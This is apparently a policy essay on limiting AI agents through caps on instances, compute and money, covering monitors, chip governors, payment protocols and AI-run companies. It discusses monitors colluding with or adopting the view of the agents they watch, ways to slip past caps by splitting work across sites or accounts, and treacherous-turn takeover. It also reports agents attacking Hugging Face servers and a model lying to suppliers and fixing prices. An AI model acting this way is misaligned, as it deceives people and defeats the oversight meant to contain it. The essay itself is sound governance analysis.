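Even good monitors raise false alarms that people must check. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, and monitors wrongly flag one harmless action in a thousand. People would have to check about 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, this would take 83 hours, or the full working day of about eleven people. Each person could then supervise roughly 900 agents, far more than ten. But human attention would still limit the number of agents, unless the developer also let AI systems decide which alarms to ignore.

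A more serious problem arises when the monitors have the same weights as the agents they watch. Suppose a monitor misses one in ten harmful actions that a developer plants as a test. If agents attempt something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, the developer might expect one unnoticed attempt in every 10,000 tasks. But the flaw that causes an agent to misclassify a harmful action as acceptable may cause the monitor to do the same. The monitor could then miss nearly all real attempts, and the rate of unnoticed attempts would be close to one in 1,000 tasks. Adding more copies of the monitor wouldn't help much, because they would tend to miss the same attempts.

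The monitor might even cooperate with the agents. If the weights give every instance an aim that people don't share, the monitor could let harmful actions through without any prior agreement.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. OpenAI estimates that its current automated monitoring would have alerted staff before the break-in. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which investigators later used to read the transcripts, tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, since most of the agents ran on a different model, but developers should still worry about a monitor that adopts the point of view of the agents it monitors.

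Developers can reduce the problem by using a monitor from another company, or an older and weaker model that is less likely to be capable of deception, though it will also understand less of what it reads. They can also have a separate program reword the agents' messages before the monitor sees them, which makes hidden signals harder to pass on. The cap is still useful alongside these measures because it limits the number of agents to 1,000 even if the monitor fails. Monitoring is useful under the cap because it can catch harm that fewer than 1,000 agents could do.

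A developer who caps instances and also uses monitors has to decide whether the monitors count toward the cap. If they do, and every agent has its own monitor, a cap of 20 allows only ten working agents. If they don't, the scheduler has to stop agents from starting workers and labeling them as monitors.

### What a count misses

Counting instances works best when they all run the same model at the same speed. A developer who moves 100 instances to hardware that runs each of them ten times faster hasn't changed the count. To get the same speedup on a shared job by adding instances instead, the developer would need a total of about 2,700 to 10,000, using Ord's range for λ. A limit of 100 could therefore become far looser without anyone changing it. To prevent this, the developer could lower the limit whenever the instances get faster, or cap their computation directly.

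Replacing the model with a stronger one has a similar effect, and it can happen without the system running faster or its computing bill rising. A cap could give stronger models more weight in the count. Based on the costs in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent might count as 16 agents running the small Qwen model. But which model did better at equal cost depended on the task, so any fixed exchange rate will be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. Some tasks may be impossible for the weaker model, however many agents run it.

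Instances also differ in how independently they act. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting this quality instead of the number of agents. They divide agency into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance;
- goal persistence, or how it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

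Boddy and Joseph propose training probes, simple programs that read these qualities from the model's internal activity, and then adjusting that activity to turn each quality up or down. Regulators could set an absolute ceiling on each quality for all systems and lower ceilings for sensitive uses. Unlike a cap on the number of instances, this would distinguish ten cautious assistants from ten agents that persist through every obstacle. The method is untested, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing across different agents and uses.

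A limit on each agent's agency could also fail to account for what agents do as a group. An agent that often asks for guidance would score low on independent operation, but this offers little protection if it accepts guidance from other agents, as one did before joining the Hugging Face attack. A limit on the number of instances could therefore address some risks that a limit on agency misses, and vice versa.

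Rapid turnover is another gap, but it increases the number of instances without increasing their total running time. If 20 instances can run at once and each lasts 30 seconds, 2,400 can run in an hour, but they provide the same 20 instance-hours of work as 20 instances running for the whole hour. Turnover mainly adds fresh attempts, which help with tasks like guessing or searching, where one success is enough. It also lets successive instances continue a project from notes. A limit on starts per day would reduce the number of fresh attempts, and a limit on total instance-hours would end the project once it was reached.

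Splitting work across accounts is harder to prevent, because the scheduler can count only the instances it can connect to one user. A company can look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or files, but people in the same office may share all three. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a plan to lift its pull request limit automatically for contributors with an older account, a previously merged pull request or membership in the project's organization. Conditions like these make a hundred new accounts less useful, since each would have to meet one before its limit was lifted, but an agent could still prepare accounts months ahead.

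No provider can see the accounts that a user has with its competitors. If five providers each allow 1,000 instances, someone with an account at every one can run 5,000 without exceeding any provider's limit. The providers could share their counts, but they would have to reveal a good deal about their customers and agree on how to identify them. Even a shared count would leave out instances that people run on their own hardware with downloaded weights.

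## Capping inference compute

A single cap on computation can limit how many instances run, how fast they run and how large their model is, while a cap on instances limits only their number. Computation also depends on accelerators, which are harder to hide than accounts because they are expensive and come from a handful of companies.

### Converting FLOP/s into instances

The number of instances that fit under a limit is

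instances = limit in FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

The model from the earlier example has 100 billion weights and needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. At 40 tokens a second, one instance uses 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s allows 125,000 instances. If the instances ran ten times as fast, or the model were ten times as large, the limit would allow a tenth as many.

| Weights used per token | Tokens per second | FLOP/s per instance | Instances under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
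|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 40 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1,250,000 |
| 100 billion | 40 | 8 × 10¹² | 125,000 |
| 100 billion | 400 | 8 × 10¹³ | 12,500 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 8 × 10¹³ | 12,500 |

The real numbers would be lower than the table's, which count only the tokens that instances write. Agents also read, and reading a new token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If each agent read nine new tokens for every one it wrote, the limit would allow 12,500 instances instead of 125,000. The limit would also be stricter if it applied to the chips' capacity instead of their actual use. It would then allow 1,000 of the accelerators in the earlier example, which serve fifty instances each, or 50,000 instances in total.

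A compute cap limits speed much better than a cap on instance count does, but it still leaves developers a reason to prefer fewer, faster instances. With λ in Ord's range, 12,500 instances running ten times as fast would finish a shared job two to three times sooner than 125,000 instances at the original speed.

The cap also limits how long instances can reason. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that a company pays mostly once for abilities gained through extra training, but pays at every use for abilities gained through longer reasoning. If a model needs 10,000 times as much computation per task to reach some level of ability, a fixed cap allows one ten-thousandth as many of those tasks at a time.

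A limit on compute can apply to a single task, to a group of connected instances or to everything a developer does internally.

### A budget for each task

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of one million output tokens per attempt, with four attempts per problem, for its set of unsolved research problems in mathematics. A token budget doesn't account for the size of the model. A million tokens from a model with a trillion weights take a hundred times as much computation as a million from one with 10 billion. A dollar budget roughly accounts for size through the price per token.

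Another Epoch AI benchmark gives some idea of how much a budget limits a strong model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Each model could delegate to sub-agents and check its remaining budget. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

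Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures, three of them new. The cheapest solutions to those three cost $363, $405 and $617, so a strict $300 limit would have stopped each of those runs before it finished. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture, for the benchmark run. Most of the extra money produced no solutions. Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

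The budget, the agent's setup and the number of attempts all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Luck also affected the results. Astra solved two of the three additional conjectures in only one of three attempts. It solved another conjecture in all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271.

A dollar cap also depends on accurate prices, which the software lacked for Astra. OpenAI had not yet published them, so the software used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 cap had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterward and excluded a conjecture that Astra had solved for $405. But Astra had planned its work around a display that showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300.

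The error produced a slightly better comparison. In a single run, with one setup and one attempt per conjecture, Astra solved two conjectures for under $300 and three for under about $550. One extra solution is very little evidence. A proper test would give the same agent several budgets and the same number of attempts at each. Adamczewski and Bloom hope someone will run such a test.

The benchmark's budget also did not limit anyone else. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

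Results on other benchmarks suggest that the effect of a budget depends on the kind of task. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of running the test fixed. Among the models that offered the best value, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose about half as fast when the cost was fixed. Fixing the cost made much less difference on competition mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two, since it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run.

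A budget per task doesn't limit the number of tasks, so someone allowed $300 per task could still spend about $220,000 on 733 tasks. But the proof that cost $617 would have needed more than one task, with the second continuing from the first one's notes.

### Aguirre's limits on connected systems

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, so that it doesn't become too powerful or too fast for people to control. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

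His accounting starts from a single output of an AI system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define four terms:

- The **compute causal graph** of an output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different. It includes training and data preparation. If another AI system produced some of the input, that system's computation counts too, and so on backward until a person has significantly changed the input.
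- **Training Compute** is the total computation in the causal graph of a neural network.
- **Output Compute** is the total computation in the causal graph of an output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- **Inference Compute Rate** is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between the two outputs.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that governments limit the total computation behind any output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate of computation to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both figures later. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nobody could train or deploy a model that exceeded either cap until an international agreement raised it.

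These definitions cover successive instances, which a cap on instance counts doesn't prevent. If an instance continues from its predecessor's notes, its output depends on the predecessor's work, so the computation of both counts toward the total. Suppose training a model took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That leaves 10²⁶ FLOP, which a system running at the maximum rate would use up in less than 12 days. It would then have to stop, unless a person had made a significant change to its input. Much depends on what counts as significant, because a company in a hurry would be tempted to have someone edit a few lines to keep the system running.

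The causal graph can also be used to decide which instances form one system. Agents that share a message board can affect each other's outputs, so their computation counts together, even if they run on different companies' models. Tracing every such influence would be very hard, since an agent that reads a web page may be reading another AI system's work. Aguirre therefore allows the total speed of the cluster to be used as an approximation when a network runs at a steady rate. This is easy to measure, but it would treat a thousand strangers' unconnected chats as one system if they ran on the same cluster.

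The rate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is very high. It would allow 12.5 million instances at 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, or a million human-level copies at the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each that Karnofsky assumes. If GPT-5 used 100 billion weights per token, the 19 trillion tokens a day that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in 2025 would need only about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The cap would then have allowed OpenAI to produce its entire output on one connected system.

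Aguirre chose the limits mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself far beyond human ability. He accepts that they are unlikely to stop general AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless they are set quite low, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for that. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would guard against a group the size that Karnofsky feared only if a million capable copies could not take over.

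### Limiting what a developer uses internally

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposes that the US government limit how frontier AI companies divide their compute. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, which includes training, experiments and running the agents that help with research. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares.

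The rule is meant to slow the development of more capable models while companies continue to earn money. It would not reduce the number of instances a company runs, because serving customers is also inference. Fewer of those instances would work for a single principal, though a customer could still assemble a large swarm.

The AI Futures Project says companies could weaken the rule by having an outside firm generate training data with their models and then buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The project would prohibit both. It adds that if the government required 100% outside use as a temporary pause, companies might generate data in advance for later training, and their human researchers would continue to find more efficient methods.

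Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is harder, since much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the research they do with their safety share. A company that used the share to improve its models would then do all the work itself and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it to 25% once the arrangement works.

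A fixed share also slows progress at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the extra time would come while AI systems are still relatively weak, and that delay is most valuable later, when progress is fastest and the risk is greatest. It would therefore prefer limits based on risk assessments, if competent assessors existed.

In November, members of the group published a simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on something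 more lasting.

Giving up three quarters of its research compute would set a company back by only about a year, according to this estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes the small setback to the fact that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A rough check supports the estimate. Going from 64% to 15% divides the compute by 4.3, and the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so the cut would set a company back by about 11 months. ChinaTalk presents this as good news for the American lead over China, but it also means that a compute cap has to be severe to slow progress much.

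A limit set as a share of compute has another weakness. It allows more computation as the company grows, which a limit in FLOP/s would not. Suppose the example company cut its capabilities work from 64% of its compute to 5%, and its total compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI reports for AI compute. In less than three years, the 5% would be as much computation as the 64% had been.

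### How efficiency gains erode a limit

Even a limit in FLOP/s becomes looser as researchers find ways to do the same work with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, the same FLOP/s can run 27 times as many equivalent instances after three years. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that at first allowed 125,000 instances would then allow about 3.4 million. Going by Ord's range for λ, the larger group would do a shared job five to ten times as fast.

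The threefold annual rate matches the main estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, but it is uncertain. They started with prices for open-weight models, which anyone can run, because competition keeps those prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. On the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, the 90% confidence interval for the annual rate runs from about 1.5 to 6.8, which over three years would mean 4 to 300 times as many instances. When they included all open-weight models instead of only those offering the best value, they found no clear improvement on that benchmark.

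Their figure may also overstate how fast a FLOP/s limit would weaken. Better software can keep a chip busier, which lowers the price of a token without reducing the operations needed to produce it. A limit set in dollars would be weakened by these software gains and by cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues report an overall fall in prices of five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 125 to 1,000 times as much after three years.

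Developers use efficiency gains to build better models as well as to run more copies of old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. A fixed compute limit might therefore allow fewer instances of the newest model each year and more instances of older ones. This helps if only the newest models are dangerous, but not if enough instances of older ones could also do serious harm.

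To hold the number of equivalent instances at 125,000, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s after three years. By Aguirre's figures, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, so the new limit would be about 37. Many more organizations own 37 accelerators than own 1,000, and the regulator would have to inspect all of those organizations. Aguirre expects this difficulty and warns that faster chips would make it worse, because a single chip might eventually exceed the threshold. He thinks limits would still provide valuable time.

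The objection is therefore strong against a permanent limit but much weaker against one meant to last two or three years. A government could also write yearly reductions into the law, so that it didn't have to win the same political argument each time. But if it assumed that efficiency would triple every year and the true gain was only 1.5-fold, the limit would soon be far too strict. It would be better to measure each year how much computation the most efficient systems need for a fixed set of tasks, and adjust the limit to match.

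Limits could also be based on what models can do. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can better understand and monitor their models. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. More efficient training wouldn't loosen such a limit, because it applies to the trained model's performance. But perplexity doesn't depend on how a model is deployed, so the limit would allow any number of instances running at any speed.

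### Checking compute across many sites

To make companies' own use of compute checkable, Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of their proposal, ask each company to log every job with its owner, chip type, running time and purpose. The company would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify them. Auditors could not read everything, because some agreements prevent the company from storing customers' data.

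Dean and Larsen say this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a cap of 15% might in practice allow 21%. The error would also exceed the 5% that the August proposal leaves for capabilities work.

Some of the error comes from classifying the jobs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower one that allows safety research and serving customers, but would rather count a harmless job by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. They also ignore jobs that use little computation.

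Compute missing from the records is a bigger problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that a company can get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An agent could similarly get around a compute cap by renting its own accelerators, which wouldn't appear in its developer's log.

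Aguirre would put some of the controls into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and need signed permission to run from a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip. Each permission would cover a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received another. The governor could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers.

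Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic. They give both software monitoring and controls built into chips their lowest rating for technical readiness, which means that even working prototypes are lacking. They give their highest rating to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting use at the data center level. A limit that had to start soon would therefore depend mostly on sales records and inspectors.

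Inference would be harder for inspectors to police than training. Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so limiting those connections can prevent it. Agents, however, can work together by exchanging text, which takes much less bandwidth. Suppose someone divides a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s among 2,000 sites of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Every site is far below the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require extra verification for a cluster, and could run 6,250 instances of the example model. Sending everything those instances wrote to other sites would require about one megabyte a second per site, which an ordinary broadband connection can carry.

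Aguirre's definitions would still count the 2,000 sites as one system, but an inspector visiting one site would see only a small cluster. Together the sites would need about 100,000 H100s. If one buyer bought them all, the purchase should be visible in sales records. If 2,000 separate companies had each bought 50, no purchase would look unusual, and a regulator would need evidence that the sites were communicating.

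## Capping the money an agent can spend or hold

An agent has to buy or rent any accelerators it adds, so a limit on its money also limits how much computing power it can add. Without such a limit, an agent could use money to get around caps on instances and computation. It could also buy things that those caps don't cover, such as a phone number, a dataset or a few hours of a person's time. Human labor is especially useful to a system without a body because a person can show identification, sign for a delivery or plug in a machine.

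How far a budget goes depends on what the agent buys. The Claude agents that did safety research for Anthropic cost $22.50 an hour each, so $100 a day would pay for about four and a half hours of one agent's work. In the earlier illustration, an instance on a rented accelerator costs six cents an hour, so the same budget would keep 69 instances running around the clock. A money cap also doesn't limit resources that an agent takes without paying, as OpenAI's agents did when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

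### Spending, holding, earning and borrowing

An agent with a spending limit can still accumulate a lot of money. Suppose an agent earns $250 a day from a small translation business and spends the $100 a day its owner allows. Its balance grows by $150 a day and reaches $54,750 after a year. If someone then raises the limit, or the agent finds a way to pay that the limit doesn't cover, the agent can spend the whole sum at once.

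A cap on holdings would prevent this. For example, the bank could move everything above $500 to the owner's account each night. The cap would have to count more than cash, because an agent that put $100 a day into prepaid cloud credit could hold $36,500 of credit after a year with nothing in the bank.

A cap on what an agent earns is the hardest of the four to justify to a business owner, who wants the revenue. An alert might work nearly as well. If an agent's income suddenly rose tenfold, someone could check whether the money came from new customers or from fraud.

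Borrowing lets an agent spend money before it has earned any. A cap on borrowing has to include unpaid bills and long contracts as well as loans. An agent that signs a three-year lease at $100 a day pays only $100 on the first day, but it has committed its owner to $109,500.

| Cap | What it limits | What it allows if used alone | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money going out | A growing balance | Card issuer or bank |
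| Holding | Cash and other assets at one moment | Earning and spending $10,000 in a day | Bank |
| Earning | Money coming in | Spending a large starting balance | Payment processor |
| Borrowing | Debts and future commitments | Spending savings | Lenders and suppliers |

### A payment, step by step

Payment companies are developing systems to cap what agents spend because people want agents to shop for them. One of the main systems is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, Google contributed AP2 to the alliance's standards work in April 2026, and Mastercard contributed a companion system for recording what a user authorized. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. AP2 is still at an early stage, and its current version, 0.2, has a pre-release number, according to The Paypers'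 *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. That version added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an example in which a user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one merchant within an hour. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how such a payment works:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a digital document that sets out what it may buy and on what terms. A "trusted surface", such as a secure screen that no language model controls, shows the mandate to the user, who signs it. The mandate also names the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it.
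2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the items and the price.
3. The agent signs a second mandate for this purchase alone. It contains a digital fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can later attach it to a different purchase. In the example, the agent does this 13 seconds after the first mandate's creation, for $199.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's card details, checks the payment against the user's limits. If it passes, the provider releases a payment credential suited to this purchase.
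5. The merchant checks that the purchase matches what it offered and what the user allowed. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. With a card, the issuing bank then approves or declines the charge as usual.
6. The merchant and the processor issue receipts. Together with the mandates, these can serve as evidence if the user disputes the payment.

The agent can't forge the user's signature or change the price that the merchant signed. It also can't alter the checks, as long as other companies run them on their own systems. AP2 requires deterministic code for every check, even at a company that uses a language model for other tasks. Its designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, which is the right assumption for a safety cap.

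But the agent writes the first draft of the mandate. If it asks for $2,000 instead of $200 and the user signs without reading, every later check will enforce the wrong limit. The agent also chooses what to buy, and an agent with harmful aims could do a lot of harm within a $200 limit. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse the user's mandate for another checkout unless it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule relies on the agent to obey it unless the companies that check payments also track which mandates have been used.

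Any limit on total spending also requires a running total. AP2 lets a user set a maximum for each payment, a budget for repeated payments, or both. To enforce the budget, somebody has to add each new payment to the earlier ones and refuse it if the total exceeds the budget. If a mandate allowed two cards from different providers and each provider kept its own total, an agent could spend $2,000 on a $1,000 budget.

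Adding payees can loosen a limit in the same way. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee a separate budget by default, so an agent with $100 for each of ten payees can spend $1,000. The company therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone adds a payee to an existing mandate. The same problem arises in a swarm if each agent has a separate budget. AP2 doesn't currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet define how eleven instances would share one budget.

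Visa has a similar scheme, but its card network does more of the checking. Visa issues a separate card token for each agent and has the user approve purchase instructions with a passkey. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, a Visa executive says the company loads the instruction, such as a $500 ceiling for a hotel, into its payment network and sends the transaction on if everything matches. Most companies involved in a card payment can't see these instructions yet. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for them to find out what a consumer authorized.

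None of the eight payment constraints that AP2 defines limits what an agent holds, earns or borrows. They also affect only payments that go through a company that checks the constraints. Anyone who has the key to a simple cryptocurrency wallet can send the money in it, and no bank can decline the payment. If an agent has the key, the agent's owner can limit its spending only by keeping the balance small or by using a wallet with built-in limits.

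### Automated trading as a precedent

Stock markets have had compulsory caps on automated spending for over a decade. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to exchanges to have controls that block any order exceeding a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must have direct and exclusive authority over these controls, so a trading client can't adjust them, just as a shopping agent can't adjust a card network's checks.

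Without an effective block, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US stocks, lost more than $460 million in 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had mistakenly left old software on one of eight servers. On August 1, 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market because it couldn't detect that it had already filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others.

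Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nobody had connected this limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff didn't make up for the missing automatic control either. An internal system had sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which increased the losses.

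This is strong evidence for putting the check before the payment. A daily report would have been useless, and so would a rule that someone should step in after ten minutes and $100 million. The case is weaker evidence about agents that try to avoid a limit. Foster points out that a trading system carries out strategies that analysts have defined, while an agent works out its own course of action. An agent that meets a block might open an account with another broker, which Knight's software would never have done, so a cap at one bank protects less against an agent than against a faulty program.

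### Agents that run a business

Whether an agent could build up a large balance depends on how good it is at making money. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tested this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

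Anthropic reported much better results that December, after switching to newer models and giving them better tools for tracking costs and customers. In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but it approved requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents supported a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. A second agent of the same kind is therefore a poor substitute for a spending limit in code.

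Simulations allow longer tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person in a single run. The model's results varied widely, and in one run it treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A later version of the test covers a full simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 started it with $500 and finished with an average of about $8,000.

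That is a 16-fold gain, but it wouldn't repeat every year, because a single vending machine has a limited number of customers. Opus 4.6's methods are more worrying. It promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers about its other offers and, in a version with competing machines, organized price-fixing. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and it may have realized that nobody real would lose money. A cap on spending wouldn't have prevented any of this, because these tactics increased its income or reduced its spending.

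In a real shop, the balance barely grew even when things went well, and Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. These tests suggest that an agent's ability to earn can improve a great deal within a year, though not that it could already fund a large expansion by honest trade. An owner who sets no holding cap because the agent always loses money may therefore have to reconsider with the next model.

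### Giving AI systems something to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, which is to let AI-run companies own property. AI systems would run each "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, but humans would own it, and the law would require it to disclose their names. An A-corp could hold money, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Eventually, agents could legally act in public only through a registered A-corp.

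Their argument has four steps:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs resources to pursue it, above all computing power.
2. If agents hold these resources through a company, a court can confiscate them.
3. An agent that would lose resources by breaking the law has a reason to obey it, even if it doesn't care about the law and feels no fear.
4. The AI systems in charge of a company will also watch the others that work for it, because one bad decision could cost them everything.

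Karnofsky and others worry about AI systems gathering resources because the systems need them. Arbel and colleagues start from the same observation but argue that this need gives people leverage over the agent.

An A-corp could have spending caps. The agent with the master key could let one instance spend up to $100 and let another look without buying. A public registry could record larger limits, such as $10,000 in one market until a certain date, and a transaction outside them would fail, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit. But these limits apply to each key, and the agent with the master key decides how many keys to issue, so seventeen instances with $100 each could spend $1,700.

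One objection to A-corps is that they would give a system a legal way to gather strength for a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned system would seek resources anyway, and would do so less visibly without a legal path. In an A-corp, the authorities could see and seize its wealth. They add that a system doing well under the law gains less by rebelling, and that other A-corps, which profit from trade, would have a reason to help stop it. People could also use the tools that A-corps develop for checking on their subordinate agents.

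These replies are convincing if the system is weaker than the courts. But a treacherous turn comes when the system believes it is no longer weaker, and the threat of confiscating its assets then does little to deter it. Help from other A-corps would also be doubtful if copies of the same model ran many of them, because the copies might all turn at once.

Another objection is that AI-run companies could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, require variety in how developers train models, or tie the permitted size of an A-corp to its record of trustworthiness. The last of these is a holding cap, but a system waiting for a chance to misbehave could easily earn a higher cap by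 behaving well until then. All of these remedies assume that voters could still overrule very rich companies.

### What a holding cap does to deterrence

If the authorities take everything a wrongdoer holds when they catch it, its expected loss is the probability of being caught times the value of its holdings. An A-corp with $1 million and a 50% chance of getting caught would expect to lose $500,000, so a fraud worth $200,000 wouldn't be worthwhile. If a cap limited its holdings to $1,000, it would expect to lose only $500, and the same fraud would be worthwhile.

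A cap that worked perfectly would also stop the A-corp from keeping the $200,000. The problem is gains that the cap doesn't reach, such as money in a hidden account. Arbel and colleagues have a point about these, because a very low cap gives an agent more reason to hide its gains and less to lose if someone finds them.

But an agent can have something to lose without holding a large balance. Arbel and colleagues count permissions and licenses as resources, and an allowance is a permission. An agent that may spend $100 a day for the next five years would lose $182,500 of future spending if its owner canceled the allowance. At a 50% chance of getting caught, that loss would deter a fraud worth up to about $91,000, even though the agent never holds more than $100. The effect fades as the allowance nears its end because the agent then has little left to lose, like the agents at OpenAI that gave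 up their own tasks to help the group attack.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner who dislikes the AI's goals could take all the company's assets as dividends and close it. They think a sensible owner of a profitable A-corp might instead pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own purposes. An owner who took out the profits every night would in effect impose a holding cap, which would weaken the incentive.

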